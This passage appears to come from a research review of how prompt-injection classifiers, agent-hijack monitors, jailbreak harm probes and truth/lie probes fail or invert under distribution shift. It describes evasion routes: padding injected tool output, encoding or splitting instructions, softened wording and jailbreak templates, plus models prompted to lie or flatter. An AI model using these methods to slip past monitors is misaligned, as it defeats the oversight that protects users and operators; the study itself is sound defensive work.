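A retention near 1 means that the weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. A negative retention means that leaving out some dataset reverses the weight's sign, so a feature that counted as evidence of danger now counts as evidence of safety, or vice versa. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counts these as shortcuts. On the larger model Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the 50 did. However, removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because others carried much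 the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop from 0.996 to 0.912.

An AUROC of 0.912 over all the datasets doesn't rule out an inversion on one of them. Most of the results for single datasets are accuracies at a fixed threshold, which can suggest whether a ranking is inverted but can't prove it. On each of the four datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless prompts, the Llama probe was right more often than it would have been by always choosing the more common label, so inversion is unlikely there. On the datasets that contain only attacks, its recall ranged from 43% to 99%, while it flagged about 7% of harmless prompts overall.

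The results were most extreme on InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of them, and a probe on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. As with the zero recalls on SAA, the Qwen probe's zero recall alone can't show an inversion.

Training on another dataset of the same kind helped much more for some attacks than for others. When Fomin left out both collections of plainly harmful requests instead of one at a time, recall on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. But leaving out all the jailbreaks, or all the indirect injections, lowered accuracy on them by only about one point compared with leaving out single datasets. Two datasets with the same label can evidently differ so much that training on one barely helps a detector catch attacks from the other.

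### Hijacked agents and unfamiliar tools

Detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls may face new threats that involve tools absent from the training data. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding the tool names at test time and changing nothing else in the records. The table gives the AUROCs on the AgentDrift benchmark.

| What the detector uses | All tools familiar | No tools familiar |
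|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, such as the number of calls and length of outputs | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Behaviour and how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| The same, with some tool names hidden during training | 0.943 | 0.794 |

Every detector still ranks attacks above harmless runs on unfamiliar tools, but the order of the first three detectors reverses, and the one that was best on familiar tools becomes the worst. The order had already changed by the time half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. Teney and colleagues found a similar reversal in the ranking of image classifiers.

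The failure comes from how each detector handles unfamiliar tools. The sequence detector has an input for "unknown tool", but no training record contained one, so training never gave that input sensible values. For the detector that counts tool calls, unfamiliar tools leave all the counts at zero, so it ranks the runs by behaviour alone, using weights that were trained to work alongside the counts. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training recovered nearly half of the sequence detector's lost performance without reducing its performance on familiar tools.

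Performance fell much further on the other benchmark, AgentDojo, where every trained detector was unable to detect attacks. Superficial differences in wording explain much of this. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training runs and only 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. A detector based on word frequencies can therefore be almost perfect on either benchmark without learning anything useful for the other.

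The length of tool outputs did reverse as a cue between the two. Hijacked runs tend to have shorter tool outputs than harmless runs in AgentDrift, but slightly longer ones in AgentDojo. The reversal was too weak to invert the detectors, but an attacker could make it much stronger by lengthening the injected text, which is part of a tool's output. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected text in each AgentDrift attack. The detector that counts tool calls then flagged 3% of attacks, down from 77%, and 19% of runs without a hijack. The sequence detector flagged none of the attacks and 4.5% of runs without a hijack. An inverted detector would produce results like these, but the researchers reported no AUROC for the padded attacks and didn't check whether those attacks would still work.

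One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It is a prompt that gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The prompt leaves out tool outputs, so the injected text never reaches the model. Nobody had trained AlignmentCheck on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, it scored 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated these scores.

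The Llama version transferred best, but on AgentDrift, where the other monitors were trained, it scored only 0.856, well below the sequence detector. It would therefore have lost a comparison run only on AgentDrift. It is also not ready to use unaided. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its own decision rule would raise about nine false alarms for each true one on AgentDojo.

### Withholding a type of attack

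Leaving out a whole dataset changes the attacks, the harmless text and the formatting at once. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, instead used a single synthetic dataset and fine-tuned a small language model to detect attacks, withholding three types: instructions encoded in a format such as base64, instructions split into pieces that the target model must reassemble, and instructions in other languages.

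The detector's accuracy was 100% with a random split of the training data and 75.5% with the three types withheld. The second figure is not much above the 66.0% that labelling every prompt as an attack would have scored, but it is far from inversion. Nearly all the loss came from encoded instructions. In a repeat of the experiment, the detector caught 18% of encoded instructions and 88% of split ones, and flagged about 8% of harmless prompts. It was still about twice as likely to flag an encoded attack as a harmless prompt. Akhi gives no AUROC, which would show whether a lower threshold could catch more of the encoded attacks.

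Other detectors transfer almost perfectly. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a probe that measures where a language model's attention goes just before it starts to answer. For each attention head, a component that weighs different parts of the input, they computed

ρ = attention on the developer's instructions / (attention on the instructions + attention on the data)

An instruction hidden in the data tends to draw attention to itself, which lowers this ratio in some heads. Qin and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of six types of injection and tested each probe on all six types. They did this for four tasks on Qwen3-8B, and every combination had an AUROC of 1.000.

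These two results differ partly because the attack types are more closely related in the attention study. Its six types are different templates for putting an instruction into the same data, and the probe measures something that all of them affect. Base64 text looks nothing like an ordinary command, so a detector that had only read plain commands had little to recognize it by. Relatedness also affected the scores of Abbasi and colleagues' word-frequency detector. It scored 0.520 on AgentDojo but at least 0.980 on parts of AgentDrift that it had never seen, with new tools and a new subject, because the same generator had written all the AgentDrift text.

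Qin and colleagues' comparison also includes a detector that did no better than chance on one model, for a clear reason. Known-answer detection gives the model a secret key to repeat and flags an injection if the key is missing from the output, on the theory that an injection will divert the model from this task. Its AUROC was 0.980 on Gemma2-2B, which injections easily divert, and 0.500 on Qwen3-8B, which kept repeating the key whether or not there was an injection.

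### The choice of harmless text

Tests of malicious-prompt detectors also differ widely in the harmless text they use. The attention study compared data containing injected instructions with clean data that had none added. A harmless email asking a colleague to correct a date might be harder to tell from an attack, because it also contains an instruction.

Akhi added just 24 encoded or split attacks to the training data, which raised combined accuracy on the remaining attacks and the ordinary harmless prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. For a harder comparison, Akhi then wrote 200 new prompts in which harmless instructions were encoded or split in the same ways as the malicious ones.

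| | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, before the 24 examples | 23% | 8% |
| Encoded, after | 96% | 91% |
| Split, before | 96% | 23% |
| Split, after | 100% | 65% |

The detector had mostly learned to flag encoding and splitting. The average of the share of attacks it caught and the share of harmless prompts it let through fell from 58% to 53% for encoded prompts, and from 86% to 68% for split ones. By this measure, the added examples made the detector slightly worse at telling encoded attacks from encoded harmless text, and much worse at doing the same with split prompts. None of the added examples was a harmless prompt in either form.

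Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector can make far more errors on harmless text than on attacks. Their best detector, another fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an AUROC of 0.998 on ordinary test data. But it flagged 38% of 1,472 harmless prompts related to security or AI, many with near certainty. One such prompt asked why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. In a balanced test, the detector caught at least 96% of every type of attack. These rates imply that it scores an attack above one of these harmless prompts in at least 59% of pairs, which is still better than chance.

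The exception in these tests was a smaller model, DistilBERT, which caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms. It flagged about 3% of harmless code, so it probably did not rank those attacks below harmless code.

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data. On prompts written in a similar way, the DeBERTa detector's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1%. On prompts drawn from public collections, the rate went from 31.4% to 31.0%, a difference well within the noise. Training on harmless examples, like training on attacks, mainly helped with text that resembled the examples.

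Most of these studies also tested ProtectAI-v2, whose results vary enormously.

| Tested by | Attacks | Harmless text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas | Jailbreaks | Prompts from the same collection | AUROC 0.986 |
| Shire and Kim | Six types of injection | Rewritten prompts from public collections | AUROC 0.974 |
| Qin and colleagues | Injections in four tasks | The same tasks without injections | AUROC 0.950 |
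| Akhi | Encoded malicious instructions | Encoded harmless instructions | Flags 98% of attacks and 88% of harmless prompts |
| Biswas | Hijacks in emails and tables | Clean emails and tables | AUROC 0.424 |

Qin and colleagues and Biswas both hid instructions in data, but the AUROC was 0.950 in the first study and 0.424 in the second. The wording of the attacks may partly explain the difference. Qin and colleagues included attacks that openly tell the model to abandon its instructions. When Shire and Kim inspected a simple word-based detector, words such as "disregard" and "directives" were among its strongest signs of an attack, but an instruction to answer in emoji doesn't need such words.

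The harmless documents had an even larger effect. At the threshold Biswas had fixed in advance, the share of attacks that ProtectAI-v2 flagged fell moderately, from 45% of direct injections to 31% of hijacks, while the share of harmless items it flagged rose from 1% to 40%.

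## Why can the attacks that succeed be the ones that look safest?

A harmful prompt does damage only if the model answers it. Models refuse many harmful prompts on their own, so a detector is most useful on the ones they would answer. But even a detector that ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones quite well can give its lowest scores among harmful prompts to the ones the model would answer.

A selection effect could make the successful attacks look safest. Suppose an airport has two metal detectors in a row, and the first stops everyone who carries a lot of metal. Any weapons that get past it contain little metal, so they give lower readings on the second detector than the stopped weapons would have. Similarly, if a language model refuses when an internal sign of harm is strong, the attacks that get past it are those with a weak sign, and a detector that reads a related sign would tend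 to give them low scores.

### The limits of the effect

A detector can be tested on harmful prompts alone, by how well it separates the ones the model answers (successful attacks) from the ones it refuses (failed attacks). If the model refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds a fixed level, and the detector measures that same signal, every successful attack scores below every failed one and the AUROC is 0. If the detector measures something unrelated, the AUROC is 0.5.

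Most real detectors would fall somewhere in between. If the two signals follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, and the model answers half of the harmful prompts, then

AUROC = ½ − (2/π) arcsin( *r* / √2 )

A correlation of 0.3 gives an AUROC of 0.36, a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.22, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.06. The share of prompts the model answers makes little difference. If it answers 27% instead of half, a correlation of 0.6 gives an AUROC of about 0.21.

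The same detector can still be good at recognising harmful prompts. Suppose the signal averages 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the model refuses any prompt above 1. It would then answer 16% of the harmful prompts. A detector that uses the same signal has three very different AUROCs.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All harmful prompts against harmless prompts | 0.92 |
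| Successful attacks against harmless prompts | 0.67 |
| Successful attacks against failed attacks | 0 |

The middle row matters most to an operator looking for successful attacks in ordinary traffic, and its value is still above chance. In this example, it would fall below 0.5 only if the model refused more than about a third of harmless prompts. Selection can therefore completely reverse the ranking among harmful prompts without making successful attacks look safer than harmless text.

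### A test with matched requests

Luo and colleagues, whose harm score ranked successful jailbreaks below failed ones, designed their study to separate harmful intent from success. They tested each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in plain form and inside one of five templates, such as a role-play, a claim of authority or a research pretext. They used each template for equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the template alone couldn't reveal whether a request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 classified the answers as harmful or not.

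Their harm score measures the model's attention to three artificial tokens inserted near the start of the prompt. The tokens always occupy the same place, so a template can't change where the measurement happens. A small classifier, trained on 2,000 other prompts, turns the attention into a score.

The templates raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. They also made harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones, lowering the AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. The score still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one in about four out of five pairs. In the bell-curve model above, its AUROC of 0.220 for separating successful attacks from failed ones corresponds to a correlation of slightly under 0.6.

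The templates don't seem to create the reversal, because the AUROC was 0.128 even for plain harmful requests, although only five of those succeeded. Some templates work more often than others, which explains part of the reversal. After Luo and colleagues adjusted for each template's average, the AUROC rose to 0.333 (95% interval 0.236 to 0.444).

The result also held under different measures of harm and success. Four other internal scores had AUROCs from 0.145 to 0.248. New answers sampled at random gave AUROCs between 0.202 and 0.252. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 of the 27 answers as harmful, but the AUROC was again 0.220.

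Luo and colleagues then computed the score inside each of three models and tested it against each model's answers. Six of the nine AUROC intervals were entirely below 0.5, and none was entirely above it. The AUROCs ranged from 0.078 to 0.190 on Qwen's answers, though only ten attacks succeeded, and from 0.386 to 0.491 on Mistral's. Mistral answered 68% of harmful requests even in plain form. If its answers depend little on how harmful a request looks, selection would have little effect.

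They also tested seven stronger attacks on Llama. The table shows how often each attack worked according to Llama Guard, and the AUROC for separating successful from failed attacks under both judges.

| Attack | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, attacked | AUROC, Llama Guard | AUROC, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 11% | 17% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| AutoDAN | 5% | 34% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 2% | 38% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
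| TAP | 2% | 16% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-N | 10% | 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Many-shot | 10% | 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| PAIR | 5% | 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Only GCG and AutoDAN are reliably inverted under both judges, while many-shot and PAIR are close to chance. The pooled AUROC is 0.313 (interval 0.212 to 0.422). However, the 23 results across models and attacks all draw on the same 200 underlying requests, and Luo and colleagues estimate that they provide only about as much evidence as 2.5 independent results. All the labels also come from automated judges, which often disagreed.

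### What happens when the score becomes a filter

Luo and colleagues turned the score into a filter, using harmless prompts to set the threshold. The filter flagged 5.7% of a second set of harmless prompts. Among the harmful requests in templates, it blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed and 14.8% of those that would have succeeded. With a looser threshold that flagged 11.1% of harmless prompts, it blocked 80.8% of failed attacks and 29.6% of successful ones.

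The filter still reduced the number of harmful answers, from 27 to 23 at the first threshold and to 19 at the second. At the first threshold, it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same false positive rate. Among the harmful requests that got through, the share that produced a harmful answer rose from 27% to 35%, because the filter blocked a larger share of the requests that would have failed than of those that would have succeeded. Passing the filter is therefore a poor sign that a harmful request will fail.

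The reversed ranking also explains only part of what the filter missed. At the first threshold, 53% of the misses were requests the filter would have missed even without a template. Another 23% occurred because the templates lowered scores in general, and 24% because of the reversal. At the looser threshold, the reversal's share rose to 53%.

### Does selection explain the reversal?

Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a template may weaken the features their score uses while separately changing the processes that determine whether the model complies. The selection effect is a simpler explanation, and one of their checks supports it. They scored prompts with each of the model's 1,024 attention heads separately. The better a head was at ranking harmful intent, the worse it was at ranking success, with a rank correlation of −0.85. When they simulated outcomes that depended only on the overall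 score, the average correlation was −0.71, or −0.82 with a different way of combining the heads. Selection alone could therefore produce most of the pattern, though it can't be shown to produce all of it.

There is also good evidence that an internal signal controls refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a single direction in the activations of each of 13 chat models. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed that successful attacks move a harmful prompt's activations towards those of harmless prompts.

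Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models they tested, but the techniques that lowered it most were not the most successful. Hiding a request among poetry-writing tasks caused one of the largest drops but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen 14B, asking the model to play an "evil confidant" worked 97% of the time despite a smaller drop. These averages compare successful jailbreaks with plain requests, so they don't directly test whether a technique's successful attempts score lower than its failed ones.

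*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured harm and refusal as separate signals in successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, which gives the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, so a detector that uses the harm signal could still catch successful DAN attacks. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal high. This result does not fit the simple selection explanation well, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active before it began to answer. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both signals.

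### Blunt wording as the common cause

Selection can occur if the detector and the model both respond to the same feature of the text, even if they share no internal machinery. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether blunt wording is such a feature, using 647 harmful requests, each written in blunt, direct and indirect versions. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries.

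Karne then gave the requests to seven monitors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The monitors included guard models, probes on Gemma's activations and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. The table covers the indirect versions.

| Monitor | AUROC, harmful against harmless | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
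|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor flagged refused requests most often, answered requests less often, and harmless prompts least often. The harm signal inside Gemma followed the same order. Refused requests averaged 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above harmless prompts, depending on the wording, while answered requests averaged 1.2 to 1.5 above. This matches the middle row of the earlier example, where successful attacks look less harmful than failed ones but more harmful than ordinary text.

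Combining monitors barely helped, as one would expect if they tend to miss the same requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, the best single monitor missed 153. All seven together missed 184 when Karne held the combined false positive rate to 1%.

Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. Adding the average difference between activations for blunt and indirect wording raised the share of answered requests the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A direction computed from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%, so the guard responds to bluntness even when it is unrelated to harm. Training the guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness raised recall on new answered requests from 24% to 89%, and the trained guard flagged only 1.1% of indirectly worded harmless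 prompts. Karne's experiments support blunt wording as one common cause, though the activation experiment used only one guard.

### Do harm monitors add anything to refusals?

A model's refusals can serve as a harm detector, though the model also refuses some harmless prompts. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used refusals as a baseline for 15 models. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, a median of 4.5%. The prompts were reworded so that harmful requests looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming.

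| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 32% |
| Text classifier that never sees the model | 33% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard did worse than refusals in 13 of the 15 models, and even a probe trained on 4,000 examples only matched refusals. Just before the reply, Latent Guard did better than refusals in 12 models, but by then its score mostly reflected the model's decision to refuse or answer. On a separate set of harmful prompts, its AUROC for ranking refused prompts above answered ones was 0.90 just before the reply and 0.71 at the end of the request. The AUROCs for ranking answered prompts above refused ones are therefore 0.10 and 0.29, similar to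 the reversal Luo and colleagues found.

A word-frequency classifier without access to the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.38 on the same task, so the wording of the prompt alone produces some of the reversal. Mishra and colleagues then compared only prompts that the same number of the other models had refused. Latent Guard's AUROC rose to 0.24 just before the reply and to 0.41 at the end of the request. The reversal at the end of the request therefore comes largely from features that make many models refuse, while the reading just before the reply also reflects the particular model's decision.

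These figures are weaker evidence about successful attacks than they seem, because a prompt counted as "answered" whenever the reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words. Much of Latent Guard's apparent advantage over refusals may therefore come from catching prompts that the model had not really answered.

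### Training on success instead of harm

If low harm scores reflect selection, a detector might do better by learning directly which attacks work. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal measurements, but labelled each harmful prompt by whether it had produced a harmful answer. Its AUROC for separating successful from failed attacks was 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the harm score. When they left one of the five templates out of training, it was still 0.875. The measurements therefore contained information about success, even though the harm score was usually lower for successful attacks than for failed ones.

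When the new score blocked as many harmful prompts as the original filter, 6.2% of the harmful prompts it let through produced a harmful answer, compared with 35% for the original filter. This comparison doesn't hold false alarms on harmless prompts constant. Models answer most harmless prompts too, so a score that rises when the model seems likely to answer could flag many of them unless a separate harm score excludes them.

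The new score was also weaker outside the five templates. When retrained and tested on 350 more varied jailbreak prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a word-frequency classifier and 0.359 for the original harm score.

In an earlier study, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes on five models to recognise which attempts had worked. On familiar methods, the probes were at least 70% accurate, and over 80% accurate for three of the models. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the missing method often fell below chance, except on Mistral, where the probes transferred better. Accuracy below chance doesn't prove that the probes ranked the new attacks backwards. The five templates in the later study were probably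 more alike than these ten methods, which could explain why that study's score transferred so much better.

A score trained on attack success may also need retraining for each new model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared how often 150 small models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The failure rates of two models had a correlation of 0.984 when the models shared an initial training run and differed only in the random order of their later safety training. For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. That is high enough that many of the same prompts work on both models, but the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both in only 27% of these pairs.

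## Do probes for truth and deception reverse when the situation changes?

Sometimes the danger is in the model's answer rather than the user's prompt. A model may state something false even though its activations contain the information that it is false, so researchers have built probes to detect such statements. These probes can reverse if true statements in the training data tend to share another feature, such as affirmative wording or agreement with what the user expects, and that feature accompanies false statements in the new data.

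### How training picks a direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own activation, a list of numbers (8,192 of them in a large Llama model). To build a truth probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and record one activation for each. The simplest probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a mass-mean probe, uses the direction

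*θ* = average activation of true statements − average activation of false statements

The score of a new statement with activation *x* is *θ·x*, and a higher score means "more likely true". A lie detector reverses the sign, but its AUROC is the same if the labels are reversed too. The AUROCs in this section are for true versus false statements unless otherwise noted.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that such probes depend on what the model has learned. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe had an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

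But *θ* contains everything that differs on average between the true and false training statements. Suppose the difference is *t* + *c*, where *t* comes from truth and *c* from a companion that goes with truth in the training data. In new data where the companion goes with falsehood instead, the difference is *t* − *c*. The average score of true statements minus that of false ones is then

(*t* + *c*)·(*t* − *c*) = |*t*|² − |*c*|²

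The probe inverts if the companion affects the activations more than truth does. This is a special case of the earlier two-cue formula, in which a reversed shortcut outweighs the real cue.

### The word "not"

Adding "not" to the true sentence "The city of Paris is in France" makes it false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could learn to detect whether the city and country are associated, which would give the wrong answer for every negated sentence.

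According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that an earlier group's truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark then studied the problem in three Llama-2 models, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers.

The probability of a text can correlate positively with truth in one set of statements and negatively in another. For affirmative statements about cities, the probability that the largest model gave a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text identified true statements well in some affirmative sets, but did worse than chance on sets where likely statements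 tend to be false.

The directions also changed between layers of a single model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter version, the direction from false to true for city statements was roughly opposite to the direction for their negations. The two were at right angles in later layers and lined up in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association, and that only later layers represent a more abstract property that resembles truth.

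In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that two directions separate true sentences from false ones. The first points the same way for affirmative and negated sentences, while the second reverses for negated ones. These correspond to *t* and *c* above, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns their sum. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) credits this account with explaining earlier failures on negation.

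If this account is right, training on both kinds of sentence should help. The average difference between true and false is then *t* + *c* for half the data and *t* − *c* for the other half, so the companion *c* cancels out over the whole set. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer, even to statements on other subjects.

### How much can the wording alone explain?

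*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared published probes with classifiers that use only a statement's words and letter sequences, without a language model. The table shows accuracies for mass-mean probes on two sizes of Llama-2. Half of the statements in every test are true, so guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
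| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

An accuracy below 50% can come from a badly placed threshold, but a very low one proves inversion. If a true statement outscores a false one, the probe must have classified at least one of them correctly, because either the true one is above the threshold or the false one is below it. On a balanced test, the AUROC therefore can't be more than twice the accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy of 7% means its AUROC is at most 0.14. The larger model's 37% on negated cities only limits the AUROC to 0.74, so it may or may not be an inversion.

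The smaller model's probe may have scored 0% because it learned little more than the order of the numbers. "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-two" is true, and "ninety-one is smaller than fifty-two" is false. A probe trained on "larger than" statements can learn that sentences with the larger number first tend to be true, and this rule is always wrong for "smaller than" statements.

The wording-only classifier scored 35% on negated cities for a different reason. It was almost useless on city-country pairs it had not seen, but the negated set reuses every pair from the affirmative set, with "not" added and the label reversed. The classifier, a set of decision trees, had memorised some pairs during training and gave them their old labels, which were now wrong. A linear classifier, which memorised less, scored 47%.

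A probe can thus score below 50% on negated sentences because the test repeats its training facts, even if it has learned nothing about truth or association. This might explain some of the larger model's 37%. It can't explain the last two rows, where the probes are almost always right although wording alone is no better than guessing. Both of those probes were trained on statements together with their opposites.

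### Does a better model solve the problem?

Bao and colleagues argue that failures on negation come more from the language model than from the probe. For each of six subjects, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Subjects with an AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
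| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 of 6 |

Four kinds of probe gave similar results on the better models. On the instruct version of Llama-3.1-70B, even simple probes transferred to negated statements for every subject, so they must have relied mostly on something that stays the same under negation. This is more impressive because the negated statements repeated the training facts, which would have lowered the score of a probe that had memorised them.

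The threshold of 0.5 is a very low bar for success, though, and a failure could be anything from chance performance to complete inversion. Model size also doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will do. In Garg's comparison, the probe on the larger Llama-2 model did much better than the probe on the smaller one on "smaller than" but much worse on negated cities.

### Telling a model to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, kept the statements the same and changed the model's instructions. They asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, and told it either to be honest or to lie. With the prompts that were most effective at making it lie, it gave the right answer less than 5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have worked out the right answer to avoid it so consistently.

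They trained a separate truth probe on each attention head's output at the last token before the answer. They labeled each statement as true or false, regardless of what the model was about to say. They then tested probes trained under the honest prompt on the lying prompt, and the other way round.

In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, many did much worse than chance, with accuracies as low as about 10%. If true and false statements were about equally common, an accuracy of 10% means an AUROC of at most 0.20. The 10% figure is the lowest among probes on about 5,000 heads, but it isn't just an outlier, because the honest and lying probes had also learned nearly opposite directions in these later layers.

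Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result around layers 19 to 23. To test this, they copied activations from an honest run into a lying run. Replacing the attention outputs in those five layers raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Replacing just 46 attention heads in the same layers raised it to 83%.

A simple explanation is that the later probes detect which word the model is about to output. Under the honest prompt, "True" follows true statements and "False" follows false ones, so a probe for the next word looks like a perfect truth probe. Under the lying prompt, the same probe is wrong almost every time. Its reading would still match the model's answer, so a monitor that compared the two would miss the lie.

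This result comes from one model that was prompted to lie, and the transfer test used one set of scientific facts. Probes on earlier layers transferred well, so using them may be a partial remedy.

### What the user expects

Ying and colleagues tested probes for many more kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Five of their datasets contain ordinary true and false claims: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and judgements about right and wrong. A probe trained on any one of the five transferred well to the other four.

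Two more datasets contain unusual lies. In the first, the model answers science questions, then sees them again with a message from a supposed expert who prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, the researchers count the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They matched each case with one in which the expert agreed with the model's original answer.

The second dataset, called expectation-inverted, puts ordinary true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user now expects false statements, Ying and colleagues label false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

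Probes trained on ordinary claims had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of unusual lie, which is close to chance. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted dataset did reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of claim.

This AUROC of 0.28 depends heavily on the labels. A probe that responded only to literal truth would score near 0 when trained on one kind of data and tested on the other, because the label "honest" marks true statements in one and false statements in the other. A probe that responded only to whether a statement is what the user expects would score near 1 in both directions. The 0.28 therefore suggests that the probe had mostly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. If the researchers had labelled the same training statements by literal truth, the probe's direction would have reversed and its AUROC would have been about 0.72.

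Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. On each dataset, including those for both kinds of unusual lie, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset. A single direction can therefore handle all these cases, even though training on only one dataset usually doesn't find it.

The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on ordinary claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern, but only with a stronger constraint on the size of the probe's weights.

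### A measure of whether two probes agree

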